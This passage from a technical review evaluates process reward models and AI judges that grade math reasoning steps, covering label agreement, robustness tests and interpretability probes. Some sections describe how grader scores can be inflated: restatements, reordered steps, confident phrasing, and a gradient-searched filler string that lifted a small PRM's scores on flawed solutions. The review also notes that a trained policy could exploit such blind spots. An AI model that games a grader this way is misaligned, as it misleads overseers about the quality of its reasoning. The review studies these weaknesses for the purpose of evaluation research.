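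In *PRO-Step* (2026), agreement between two judge models depended heavily on the question they had to answer. The paper trains a PRM for a system that searches documents before answering, and compares its judge model's labels with those of a stronger model. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. To label a reasoning step, the judges had to decide whether a passage provided "new useful information", which the paper describes as subjective. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so 0.12 is a rough figure.

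The next table applies four of these labelling methods to the same kinds of step.

| Step | First-major-mistake rule | PRM800K rule | VersaPRM prompt | Monte Carlo label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but unexplained (derivation D) | correct | positive or negative | probably bad | correct |
| Restatement of the question | correct | neutral | acceptable | correct if the completer can solve the problem |
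| False step that a later step repairs | incorrect | negative | bad | correct if the completer also repairs it |
| Sensible attempt that leads nowhere | correct unless it has to be undone | probably neutral | good or bad | depends on the completer |

None of the differences in the first row involves a mistake. A PRM trained on one of these labels and tested against another would appear to make errors on every step like D, even if it had perfectly learned the rule behind its training labels.

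### GPT-5-mini against the PRM800K labels

The largest comparison between a model and human step labels is in *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026). GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI (listed as gpt-5.4-mini in the technical settings), graded 594,690 steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound. It rated 83.1% of them sound, compared with 91.3% according to the human labels.

The gap depends heavily on where a step occurs in the trace.

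| Position in the trace | Sound according to people | Sound according to GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 89.7% | 92.4% |
| Second fifth | 92.3% | 88.3% |
| Third fifth | 92.3% | 82.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 91.2% | 74.1% |
| Last fifth | 92.1% | 59.9% |

Step length also matters, but mostly above 200 characters. The model's pass rate was 7 to 10 points below the human one for steps up to that length, and about 30 points below for longer steps. Researchers have found the opposite in some PRMs, a preference for long steps. However, only 3% of the steps here were longer than 200 characters. Long steps also tend to come late in a trace, so position may explain part of the length effect.

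In a sample of 1,000 steps, the model was strictest on computation (14.6 points below the human rate), verification (11.9) and inference (10.8). It was close to the human rate on steps that set up a problem or chose a strategy. GPT-5-mini had also sorted the steps into these types, but when a second model, GLM-5.2, re-sorted 200 of them, it chose the same type only 52% of the time. The two models agreed on 91% of the steps that GPT-5-mini had labeled computation but only 12% of those it had labeled verification, so the computation figure is much more reliable than the verification figure.

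Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more likely to fault steps as the context gets longer, or that it confuses the soundness of a step with the correctness of the final answer. The model and the human labellers may also follow different conventions. If GPT-5-mini marks an early step as wrong, it may fault every later step that relies on it, while the labellers, who saw no error there, judged those steps sound. The gap would then widen along the trace even if the model or the labellers had made only one mistake. It would help to separate these explanations if late steps were compared between traces where the model had faulted an earlier step and traces where it had not.

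The treatment of neutral steps also complicates the comparison, which counts a step as sound only if its human label is positive. Counting neutral steps as sound would raise the human pass rate and widen the gap, so their treatment can't explain why the model looks too strict overall. But it could explain why the model looks too lenient early on. In the first fifth of a trace, GPT-5-mini's pass rate for restatements was 9.7 points higher than the human rate. An early restatement is a typical neutral step, correct but without progress, and a grader asked only about soundness should pass it. The effect on the total is hard to judge because the researchers filtered the data first. Only 73.1% of the steps in the full dataset have a positive label, so the filter apparently removed many of the neutral and negative ones.

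Similar pass rates can also hide disagreement about individual steps. In the sample of 1,000, the human labels marked 84 steps as unsound. GPT-5-mini faulted 162 steps, but only 18 of them were among those 84. This is little better than chance, since 162 steps picked at random would have included about 14 of the 84.

### What feedback changed

The researchers then told the model how its grades differed from the human ones. They calculated its overall gap, its gap for each type of step and how the gap changed with a step's position. They added a few plain sentences describing these results to the grading instructions and had the model grade the 1,000 steps again. The feedback used example steps separate from the ones the model regraded, except in the main run, where it included statistics from the whole dataset.

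| Result on 1,000 steps | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the human pass rate | 7.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Sound steps faulted | 144 | 76 |
| Unsound steps faulted (of 84) | 18 | 17 |
| Agreement with human labels | 79.0% | 85.7% |

Agreement rose mainly because the model faulted fewer steps. Passing every step would have given 91.6% agreement without finding a single error. Murugaboopathy and colleagues therefore tested whether the model had become better at separating sound steps from unsound ones, using a balanced set of 84 of each. Agreement on this set rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, and they conclude that the feedback made the model more lenient rather than more discerning. This is plausible, but the test is weak. Judging from the published scores, the model faulted only six of the 84 sound steps before the feedback and three after it, so it had little room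 to improve on those steps.

Telling the model only that it was too strict overall raised agreement to 85.3%, and giving it the full profile did no better in the same comparison. One sentence about its pass rate should not have helped so much if the model couldn't follow late computations. This suggests that a good part of the gap came from different standards for how much doubt justifies faulting a step. Feedback like this can't determine whose standard is better. The researchers acknowledge that their method moves a model towards the human labels rather than towards validity itself, and that it can't detect a systematic bias in those labels.

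There are reasons to suspect the PRM800K labels as well as the model. Before any feedback, GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.15 for finding unsound steps on PRM800K. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the unsound steps a model finds with how many of the steps it flags are unsound. On ProcessBench, where three annotators had to agree, GPT-5-mini scored 0.52. GLM-5.2 scored 0.14 on PRM800K, even though its pass rate was within 1.4 points of the human pass rate. Part of the difference between the benchmarks may reflect their shares of unsound steps, since F1 tends to rise when unsound steps are more common. If the two models usually faulted the same PRM800K steps, the labels for those steps would be worth checking by hand.

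The same study also shows how much information about human labels a grader can get without reading the reasoning. The researchers trained decision trees on 1,000 human labels, using GPT-5-mini's verdict on each step and the step's type, position and length, but none of its text. For each of 7,348 problems, the researchers ranked the available traces by average step score. The top trace had the correct answer for 15.2% of the problems when they used GPT-5-mini's raw verdicts, 27.5% with the human labels and 28.9% with the trees. The human labels were at a disadvantage because they are all-or-nothing and produce many ties, which the trees' graded scores break. A step's position may also have indicated whether its trace was faulty, because labelling usually stopped at the first error, so faulty traces have fewer labelled steps near the end.

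## What happens to scores when reasoning is reworded or broken

Editing a trace and scoring it again avoids some of the problems with step labels, because the experimenter only has to know how the edit should affect a step's score, not what the right score is. Rewording a step should not change its score, while breaking the logic should lower it. Several research groups have run these two tests on publicly available graders.

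### Rewording within a step

To build PRM-BiasBench, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, edit the solutions in ProcessBench in eight ways. Four of the edits change only a step's format, by rewording it, lengthening it, shortening it, or reordering its clauses. In one example, a step divides both sides of an equation by 4. The longer version also writes out the equation and takes more than twice as many words.

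The researchers scored the traces with both Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues built, and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They used the lowest step score as the trace score for Qwen's PRM and the last step score for Skywork's. All four edits had small effects, with average changes of −0.01 to −0.03 for Qwen's PRM and −0.02 to −0.04 for Skywork's. Neither PRM rewarded longer steps, since lengthening and shortening both lowered the scores slightly.

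The researchers' filtering of the edits may have made the PRMs look a little steadier than they are. GPT-4o checked that each rewording kept the meaning, but people reviewed only the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5. This review removes bad edits that caused large score changes but leaves in any that caused small ones. A shift of 0.04 can also matter. In best-of-N selection, it will matter only when two solutions score almost the same, but in reinforcement learning with the weak KL penalties that are common there, a gap much smaller than that can determine which wording the model ends up using.

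Reward models that score whole responses seem to be less steady than those that score steps. *reWordBench* (2025) tested leading whole-response models with edits that preserve the meaning of a response or the ranking between responses. Accuracy dropped substantially even after minor edits, sometimes to well below chance.

### Adding and moving whole steps

*EST-PRM* found much larger effects in PRMs as well. Its researchers had a Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, planted an error in half of the solutions, and kept 4,687 traces after filtering. They then made three kinds of edit:

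- adding restatements, such as a line that sums up the progress so far
- moving steps where the argument allows it, such as computing b before a when the next step needs both
- opening steps with a confident phrase, such as "Clearly" or "By definition"

The table shows the share of traces whose score rose by more than 10% of its original value.

| PRM | Restatements added | Steps moved | Confident phrases added |
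|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

RLHFlow's PRM looks the most robust, but its scores correlated only weakly with correctness even before any edit, at 0.10 compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for the other four PRMs.

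The first row seems to contradict PRM-BiasBench, where the scores from Qwen's PRM barely changed, but the edits differ in size. One example in *EST-PRM* adds two restatements to a three-step solution, which is a bigger change than rewording its steps. The effect on Qwen's PRM was also stronger on grade-school problems, where solutions are short and each added step makes up a larger share of the solution.

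The aggregation rule probably matters more. *EST-PRM* averaged the step scores for all five PRMs, and added steps can raise an average but not, by themselves, a minimum. The 47.6% therefore reflects both Qwen's PRM and the averaging rule, and a developer who used the minimum step score would probably see far less inflation from restatements.

The two studies also measured different things. One counted a score as inflated if it rose by more than 10%, a threshold that low scores reach more easily. A rise from 0.30 to 0.34 counts, but one from 0.85 to 0.93 doesn't, and no score above 0.91 can qualify. Many traces can therefore count as inflated even when the average change is small or negative. With Math-Shepherd, restatements inflated 22.4% of the scores but lowered the average by 0.027. The paper doesn't give the average change for Qwen's PRM, which would be the natural figure to compare with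 PRM-BiasBench.

Even a small average change in scores can make faulty traces harder to tell from sound ones if the faulty traces gain the most. Suppose a faulty four-step trace averages 0.5 and a sound one averages 0.9. Adding two restatements that each score 0.9 to both traces raises the faulty one to 0.63 and leaves the sound one at 0.9, so the gap shrinks by a third. Something like this may have happened in the experiment, where restatements cut the correlation between score and correctness from 0.43 to 0.35 for Qwen's PRM and from 0.38 to 0.25 for Math-Shepherd.

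By contrast, adding neutral filler to the traces reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012. This suggests that restatements do more than lengthen a trace, although the comparison is less clear because the paper doesn't specify whether the filler formed separate steps. The edits also had little effect on a general-purpose Llama model that graded each whole trace as 1 for correct or 0 for flawed, lowering its correlation by at most 0.014. This grader has no step scores to average, so the result is consistent with the explanation based on aggregation, but the grader differs from the PRMs in too many other ways for the result to confirm it.

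### When the order of steps matters

Moving steps adds nothing to a trace, so the average changes only if the PRM scores the same steps differently in their new positions. For some PRMs, even a perfect grader would fail this test, although a changed average looks like a clearer failure than the inflation from restatements.

Math-Shepherd and Skywork's PRM, the two models most affected by moved steps, estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from each point in the trace. Suppose a solution needs a key idea, which raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.9, and a routine calculation, which leaves it unchanged. If the idea comes first, the two steps and the conclusion that follows them all score 0.9, so the average is 0.9. If the calculation comes first, the scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and the average falls to 0.77. The order changes the average even though every estimate is right. The last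 score, which Tiwari and colleagues used for Skywork's PRM, is 0.9 in either order.

*EST-PRM* also used the PRM's scores to choose some of its moves. One of its three strategies put the highest-scoring movable step first, and another put it last. The results therefore show what someone gaming the score could achieve, rather than how often ordinary reordering matters. PRM-BiasBench made a milder change, rearranging clauses within a step ("Josh now has 4 apples, since he had 2 and got two more") but never moving a step.

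Moving steps sometimes broke the argument. Three annotators checked 500 edited traces and found the reasoning damaged in 11.3% of those with moved steps, compared with 3.6% of those with restatements. The researchers removed the flagged traces, but most traces were never checked. Broken arguments still don't justify the inflated scores, because a good grader would have given them lower scores.

### Longer wording of the same step

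In *CoLD*, Zheng and colleagues lengthened the steps of existing solutions. They either repeated each step's text or had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite it, telling the model to expand each step slightly and leave any mistakes in place. The longer versions consistently scored higher, and added steps can't explain this because the number of steps stayed the same. People checked 300 of the rewritten pairs and found that 95.3% kept the original meaning.

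This conflicts more directly with PRM-BiasBench, where longer steps scored slightly lower. The size of the edits doesn't explain the conflict, because CoLD's published rewrites are, if anything, more restrained than the example in PRM-BiasBench. A difference in graders might explain it, but Zheng and colleagues don't say which PRM they used for this experiment. One candidate is a PRM they had trained themselves on the PRM800K labels.

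Another difference is that CoLD compared the scores of individual steps, while PRM-BiasBench compared trace scores, which can hide a change in a step. If a longer wording raises a middle step's score from 0.7 to 0.8, the last step's score may stay the same, and the minimum changes only if that middle step had the lowest score.

Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to rise. Changing the numbers in the question, another edit in PRM-BiasBench, lowered the scores from Qwen's PRM by 0.85 on average, so the original traces in that test must have averaged at least 0.85. If the traces that GPT-4o lengthened scored about as high before the edit, the test could hardly have shown a preference for length, even one that was strong for doubtful steps. Breaking the results down by starting score would test this.

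The strength of the preference for length in CoLD is unclear because the paper only plots scores against lengths and gives no average change. A longer wording can also deserve a higher score. For example, writing out 8x = 12 before dividing makes the step easier to check. The repeated steps could have ruled out this explanation, since repetition adds no justification, but the published plot covers only the rewritten steps. These limitations, along with GPT-5-mini's tendency to grade long steps more harshly than people do, make it hard to defend a general rule that graders favor length.

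### Breaking the logic without changing the style

Tiwari and colleagues say the other four edits in PRM-BiasBench should lower the score. In three of them, GPT-4o edited only the question, by changing its numbers, replacing it with an unrelated one, or removing it. The fourth adds a false assumption to a step of the solution. The table gives the average score changes from the paper's appendix.

| Edit | Qwen's PRM | Skywork's PRM |
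|---|---|---|
| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper's main text describes two of these results differently from its table. According to the text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalizes swapped questions, with most of the changes around −0.8, while Qwen's PRM largely ignores them. In the table, Qwen's PRM reacts more strongly than Skywork's. The two accounts of Skywork's PRM can't both be right, because the table gives an average change of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25. With those figures, no more than about 15% of the scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more.

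According to the text, Qwen's PRM gave some traces with false assumptions the maximum penalty but barely penalized many others. The average of −0.78 fits this if about a fifth of the traces were barely penalized. But an appendix caption states that Qwen's PRM misses false assumptions, which is hard to reconcile with either the text or the average. Only the result for changed numbers has no such conflict. Qwen's PRM penalized that edit heavily, about twice as much as Skywork's did.

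Some of the apparent misses may also reflect a reasonable standard. In the paper's example of a false assumption, the task is to find a remainder after division by 20, and the edited step adds the assumption that a and b are both greater than 20. If the calculation never uses that assumption, a grader could treat it as a careless remark and pass the step. A strict grader would object because the question doesn't grant it. As with derivation D, the right score depends on the standard. The filtering makes the problem slightly worse because people reviewed only large score changes. If an edit failed to break the argument and the score rightly didn't change, only GPT-4o checked the edit.

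### Removing the question or swapping it

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) made similar edits and tested how well the graders could still choose between solutions. They used PRMs from Skywork and RLHFlow and took the last score as the trace score. The averages below cover four sets of math problems and are calculated from the paper's results for each set, because two of its printed averages don't match those results.

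| What the grader saw | Skywork's 7B PRM, best of 16 | RLHFlow's PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 67.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps missing | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps missing | 65.5% | 29.7% |
| Solution with another question | 64.5% | 23.2% |
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |

Removing the question had little effect, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the PRMs judge whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it solves the problem. The first column is weak evidence for this because selection improved accuracy by only three points even with the full input, so there was little gain to lose. In the second column, selection added 8.2 points with the question and 6.3 without it, so removing the question eliminated nearly a quarter of the gain.

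A careful person could also grade many solutions without seeing the question, because solutions tend to repeat the relevant facts. This fails for Derivation C, where the grader needs the question to see that the count of 49 terms is wrong. If most of the errors in the sampled solutions were algebra slips, a sound grader would do almost as well without the question. The experiment doesn't separate errors that are visible in the solution from those that depend on the question. Separating them would show whether the PRMs use the question when they need it.

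The result for swapped questions is more favorable to the PRMs than Xu and colleagues suggest when they treat the drop in accuracy as a sign that the graders depend on superficial consistency. Every candidate solution is wrong when paired with an unrelated question, so a sound grader would give them all low scores and have no good basis for choosing between them. Its accuracy should then fall to roughly the level without selection, as the PRMs' accuracy did in both columns.

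These results also bear on the conflict between the main text of PRM-BiasBench and its appendix. Swapping the question lowered the selection accuracy of Skywork's 7B PRM much more than removing it did. This fits the main text, where swapped questions cause a large drop in scores, better than the appendix table, which gives that PRM the same average change and standard deviation for both edits. The support is only indirect, because selection accuracy depends on how a PRM ranks solutions and not on how far its scores fall.

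The results of removing steps are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues found that scores changed a lot when they removed half of the steps, and most when they left only the final answer. They attribute this to reliance on learned patterns of reasoning, but a grader of reasoning should change its scores when the reasoning is removed.

### Replacing a step with commentary

*FluffInjector* (2026) tests for missing reasoning more precisely by replacing 25% to 40% of the steps in sound solutions with remarks that sound useful but contain no inference, such as a reminder to slow down and check the negative signs. The number of steps and the final answer stay the same. The graders were general-purpose language models acting as judges, not PRMs. They often approved the altered solutions, and GPT-4.1 did so 37.4% of the time.

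Every remaining step in such a solution can still be true, but the solution lacks the justification for going from one step to the next, much as derivation D states a correct sum without explaining the 25. Some of the approvals may therefore come from judges that looked for false statements and found none, which would still be a serious weakness in a grader of proofs.

A smaller model that the researchers trained on this kind of data approved only 2.7% of the damaged solutions. So a grader can learn to tell the two versions apart, but it might do so by recognizing the commentary rather than detecting the missing steps. Adding the same remarks to a solution without removing any steps would test this, because a model that had learned to follow the argument would still approve it.

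### How many incorrect steps graders accept

*PRMBench* covers more kinds of damage than the tests so far. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built it by taking correct solutions from PRM800K and having GPT-4o introduce errors such as false statements, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. It has 6,216 problems and labels for more than 83,000 steps. Agrawal and colleagues compared five graders on it. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, applies the ratio that governs best-of-N selection to single steps. A grader that guessed at random would get a ratio of 1.

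| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 1.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 1.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 1.7 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 2.0 |

Qwen's PRM accepts almost everything. Agrawal and colleagues see this leniency as typical of PRMs, but in their own table GenPRM, which writes a critique before its verdict, is too strict. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), another test of step grading, also found that some PRMs lean heavily towards high scores and others towards low ones.

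The 30.7% needs some care because PRMBench counts not only logical errors as incorrect, but also redundant steps and circular ones, in which the reasoning returns to an earlier step. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps don't affect correctness, so a grader that judges substance should accept them.

These two categories account for roughly 27% of the steps labeled incorrect. If Qwen's PRM accepted all of them, it would have rejected about 42% of the incorrect steps in the other categories. Even on this generous assumption, the PRM misses more than half of the errors that matter. A few of the labels may also be wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved a little over 92% of the edits, but the remaining 8% can't explain a shortfall this large.

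Such a grader can still be useful for choosing between solutions. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs pick the best of eight solutions to problems from several math benchmarks, and the PRMs' average accuracies on two of the benchmarks all fell between 72.7% and 75.1%. PRMs that did well on PRMBench did no better at this than the others. Math-Shepherd, which scored below chance on PRMBench, came out slightly ahead of Qwen's PRM. The differences are too small for the order to mean much, but the results show that a PRM's success at selecting solutions is not evidence that it can find faulty steps.

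### Are PRMs fluency detectors?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". They base this partly on the results of training models against the PRMs and partly on the edited traces, where scores held steady under rewording and did not fall for some corruptions.

The steady scores neither support the conclusion nor count against it. A sound verifier would give reworded steps the same scores, and so would a fluency detector, because GPT-4o writes fluently and its reworded steps were presumably about as fluent as the originals. Valid reasoning written in clumsy language would distinguish the two, since a drop in score would probably be due to fluency. None of the edits in these studies were meant to make a valid solution clumsy.

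The case therefore depends on the missed corruptions, and here the evidence is mixed. When GPT-4o changed the numbers in the question and the solution stayed the same word for word, the scores from Qwen's PRM collapsed. A pure fluency detector could not have reacted like that, because the solution was exactly as fluent as before. The PRM must have compared the solution with the question, though it may only have looked for the same numbers in both. That would make it a consistency detector, as Xu and colleagues argue, which could pass this test without following any of the inferences.

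Errors inside the reasoning are harder to catch by matching numbers. *EST-PRM* used a model to change one step near the middle of a correct solution, for example by flipping a sign, and make the later steps follow from the mistake. In a sample of 200 such traces, 98% kept the style of the original. A grader that relied only on style could barely distinguish these traces from correct ones, but the scores of four of the five PRMs still had correlations with correctness of about 0.4. Those correlations are far from good, and they may come partly from clumsier errors in the solutions that the researchers didn't alter. The trace scores may also understate how many errors the PRMs detected, because averaging the step scores hides a single bad step among many good ones.

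Confident language had little effect on them either. Adding phrases like "Clearly" reduced the correlation by at most 0.02. On PRMBench, where an overall score of about 50 corresponds to guessing, Qwen's PRM scored 78.5 on false claims made with great confidence, its best result in any category of error, and 71.8 on ordinary false statements. The two categories contain different errors, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that a confident tone helps errors go undetected.

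The best evidence for the fluency claim concerns one small PRM. Tiwari and colleagues used the gradients of Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM to search for a string of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions when appended to them. When they appended the same string to eight flawed solutions to other problems, the average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which add nothing to an argument. But the same method raised scores from the 7-billion-parameter version by only 0.06 and didn't raise scores from Qwen's PRM. For Qwen's PRM, the researchers placed the string before the solution and used the minimum score, so the three results aren't fully comparable.

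The larger PRMs do some checking, especially of whether a solution matches its question, but they miss many errors inside the reasoning. "Fluency detector" is therefore too strong a description, since an unreliable verifier would produce the same pattern. A policy could exploit such a verifier's blind spots just as well as a fluency detector's.

Nearly all of these edits also keep the original solution's method. Rewording derivation A gives another version of the textbook formula, and corrupting it gives something like derivation C. Neither produces derivation B, which reaches the sum by cancelling squares. A PRM could therefore give a solution the same score however it is reworded and still reject every valid solution that uses an unusual method.

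PRMBench comes closest to testing how graders score unusual but valid solutions. One of its categories consists of 165 correct solutions that the language model QwQ wrote to solve the same problems in different ways. Qwen's PRM scored 99.7 on them, but it accepts nearly everything, and because the category contains no errors, a grader that accepted everything would have scored at least as well. A proper test would pair each unusual but valid solution with a flawed one that is just as unusual.

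## Graders on unfamiliar styles of reasoning, and what they respond to inside

Most PRMs learn from tidy, step-by-step solutions, but many newer models, known as reasoning models, work through a problem at length before they answer. They try several approaches, check their results and correct mistakes. A PRM may therefore have to grade a sound argument in a style that was rare in its training data.

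*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) prints several models' attempts at the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. NuminaMath-7B, a standard mathematical model, worked in neatly numbered steps. It grouped the terms into 50 pairs worth −1 each and got −50, but then added 100 a second time and answered 50. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, reached the correct answer of −50 and kept checking it. Along the way it recalled a general formula, tested it on the first two terms, got −3/2 instead of −1, and replaced the formula. A grader that rewards format would probably prefer NuminaMath-7B's solution.

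### Step selection for seven models

Dontsov and colleagues tested whether the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM could guide both kinds of model. They ran a guided search with five candidates for each step, where a step ended at a blank line. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without and with this guidance.

| Model | Reasoning model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
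| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | no | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | no | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | no | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | no | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | yes | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | yes | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

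The standard models improved on every benchmark, sometimes by 70% or more in relative terms. The reasoning models got worse in eight of nine cases, by up to 14%. DeepSeekMath was also trained with reinforcement learning but had not learned to write long exploratory traces, and it improved with guidance. The researchers therefore suspect that the exploratory style, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the decline, although this evidence comes from a single model.

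The ninth case is a large exception: DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, a bigger gain in percentage points than any standard model achieved. The paper's text describes the failure on reasoning models as consistent and doesn't mention this result. The 41.5% may be a misprint, because it is the only one of the 21 results that exceeds the rate of getting at least one correct answer in four unguided attempts (32% here). If the figure is correct, the paper's conclusion is too strong.

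Several of the losses are small. GPT-OSS-20B's two points on MATH500 amount to ten problems out of 500, about the size of the sampling error. Qwen3-8B also had little to gain on that benchmark, since four unguided attempts solved only 75% of the problems, compared with 74% for one. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B had more room to improve, since four attempts solved 65% of the MATH500 problems, but guidance still reduced its accuracy from 54% to 49.4%.

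That starting figure of 54% is surprisingly low. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, measured 89.6% on MATH500 for a similar 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Their model had some further training, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A length limit that cut off many traces before they reached an answer could explain it. If so, guidance might lower accuracy just by selecting longer steps, however well the PRM judged them.

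Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, found a similar problem when selecting complete solutions rather than individual steps. They used the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen's PRM to choose among 8 to 64 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two much stronger reasoning models. The PRM helped little or not at all, and often did worse than taking the most common answer. The most common answer is harder to beat than a single attempt, but the result makes it less likely that the step-by-step search alone caused the losses.

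### Predicting scores from early layers

Dontsov and colleagues then looked inside the PRM, which processes text in 28 successive layers. They collected its scores for 12,000 steps from each model and used five-sixths of the steps to fit linear probes, which are linear regressions that predict the scores from the activations, or internal numbers, of one layer. They tested the probes on the remaining steps and measured success by R², the share of the variation in scores that a probe predicts.

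For standard models, R² began near zero and rose gradually to a peak in the second half of the network, while for reasoning models it exceeded 0.6 from the second layer. Early layers mostly represent individual words and their immediate surroundings, so the researchers conclude that the PRM scores exploratory traces by shallow pattern matching.

That is a plausible reading, but a PRM that checked every step could produce the same result if wording correlated with validity. For example, if steps beginning "So the total is" are usually right and steps beginning "Maybe" are usually wrong, a probe could predict much of a perfect grader's score from the opening words. This would show that the early layer contains useful information, but not that the PRM relies on it. R² also kept rising in later layers for the reasoning models, so the surface features did not determine the whole score. Comparing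 only steps with similar openings and lengths would show how much of the early prediction depends on wording.

### Fifty features

The second analysis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and ideally each feature corresponds to one recognizable pattern in the text. Dontsov and colleagues trained one for every layer, with 32,768 features each, and examined the features of layer 15. They calculated how strongly each feature preferred exploratory traces:

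preference = a_R / (a_R + a_S)

Here a_R and a_S are the feature's average activations per token on traces from reasoning models and standard models, respectively. A feature that fires equally on both gets 0.5, and one that fires three times as strongly on the reasoning models' traces gets 0.75. Fifty features scored reliably above 0.7. Ten of them responded to mathematical content or discussion, including one for words such as "remainder", "slope" and "perimeter". The other 40 responded to spacing, special characters, punctuation and similar details.

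The researchers take this 80% as direct evidence that the PRM relies on style. However, they chose the 50 features for separating two kinds of writing that differ conspicuously in layout and punctuation. Even a PRM that judged reasoning perfectly would have to represent punctuation to read the text, and this selection would find those features. The 50 also make up only 0.15% of the dictionary, so the result is little evidence of what the PRM responds to overall. The researchers also did not alter any feature to see whether the score changed.

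Their statistical validation doesn't solve this problem. It confirmed the preferences on 36 held-out comparisons between a reasoning model and a standard one, but these drew on the same 21 sets of traces as the 72 comparisons used for selection. At most, it shows that the features reliably distinguish the two styles, which is not in dispute.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, explain why this way of choosing features tends to find surface cues. Suppose a word such as "wait" contributes a strength of 1 along a single direction, while the varied content of the reasoning contributes about 0.1 along each of 100 directions, giving both the same total energy. If the penalty that keeps the autoencoder sparse subtracts 0.25 from each strength and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue keeps a strength of 0.75 and almost all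 the reasoning content is lost. The paper proves versions of this both for such penalties and for autoencoders that keep only the strongest features, as those of Dontsov and colleagues do.

Ma and colleagues also tested six general-purpose language models for features that fire more on reasoning than on ordinary text. Inserting a few associated words into text without reasoning noticeably activated 45% to 90% of these features, depending on the setup. For 248 of the rest, another language model searched for text without reasoning that activated the feature and for paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 passed as a reasoning feature. The test was strict and covered only individual features, so the models may represent reasoning in combinations of features. But if most features selected this way respond to surface cues in general-purpose models too, finding 40 format features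 among 50 is not evidence of a defect specific to Qwen's PRM.

Changing the features gives better evidence about what affects a score. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen's PRM and Math-Shepherd. They looked for features that behaved differently on wrong steps with high scores than on all other steps, and averaged the PRM's score over the typical values of those features. This lowered the wrong steps' scores by about 0.04 on average, while editing random features had almost no effect. Average accuracy in guided search rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on a set of competition problems.

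These features therefore affect the score slightly. One step in the paper impossibly required x to be at least 5 and at most −5, yet it scored 0.973, and an average reduction would leave it above 0.93. It is also unclear whether the features represent style, because the comparison group included low-scoring steps, so some of the selected features may simply accompany high scores of any kind. The experiment used short standard solutions, so nobody has yet shown by this method that format features cause graders' trouble with exploratory traces.

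### Blank lines and withdrawn mistakes

The way the researchers divided the traces could cause part of the problem. A paragraph in an exploratory trace may contain only "Wait, let me check that", which is neither valid nor invalid, so a PRM choosing among five such fragments has little to evaluate.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, compared splitting reasoning traces at blank lines with splitting them at words that signal reflection. For each of 30 competition problems, PRMs chose one of ten solutions from a small reasoning model, at most two of which were correct. The splitting method changed each PRM's result by at most one problem. Qwen's PRM chose correctly on 10 or 11 problems, whereas random choice would average at most six, so it can distinguish good exploratory traces from bad ones to some extent. Splitting at blank lines matters little when it ranks complete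 traces, but could matter more in a search like the one Dontsov and colleagues ran, where every fragment leads to a separate decision.

Self-correction is another possible cause. Few training labels mark any step after the first error as correct, so a PRM may learn that a solution never recovers from an error. Yang and colleagues tested this on solutions that all had correct answers.

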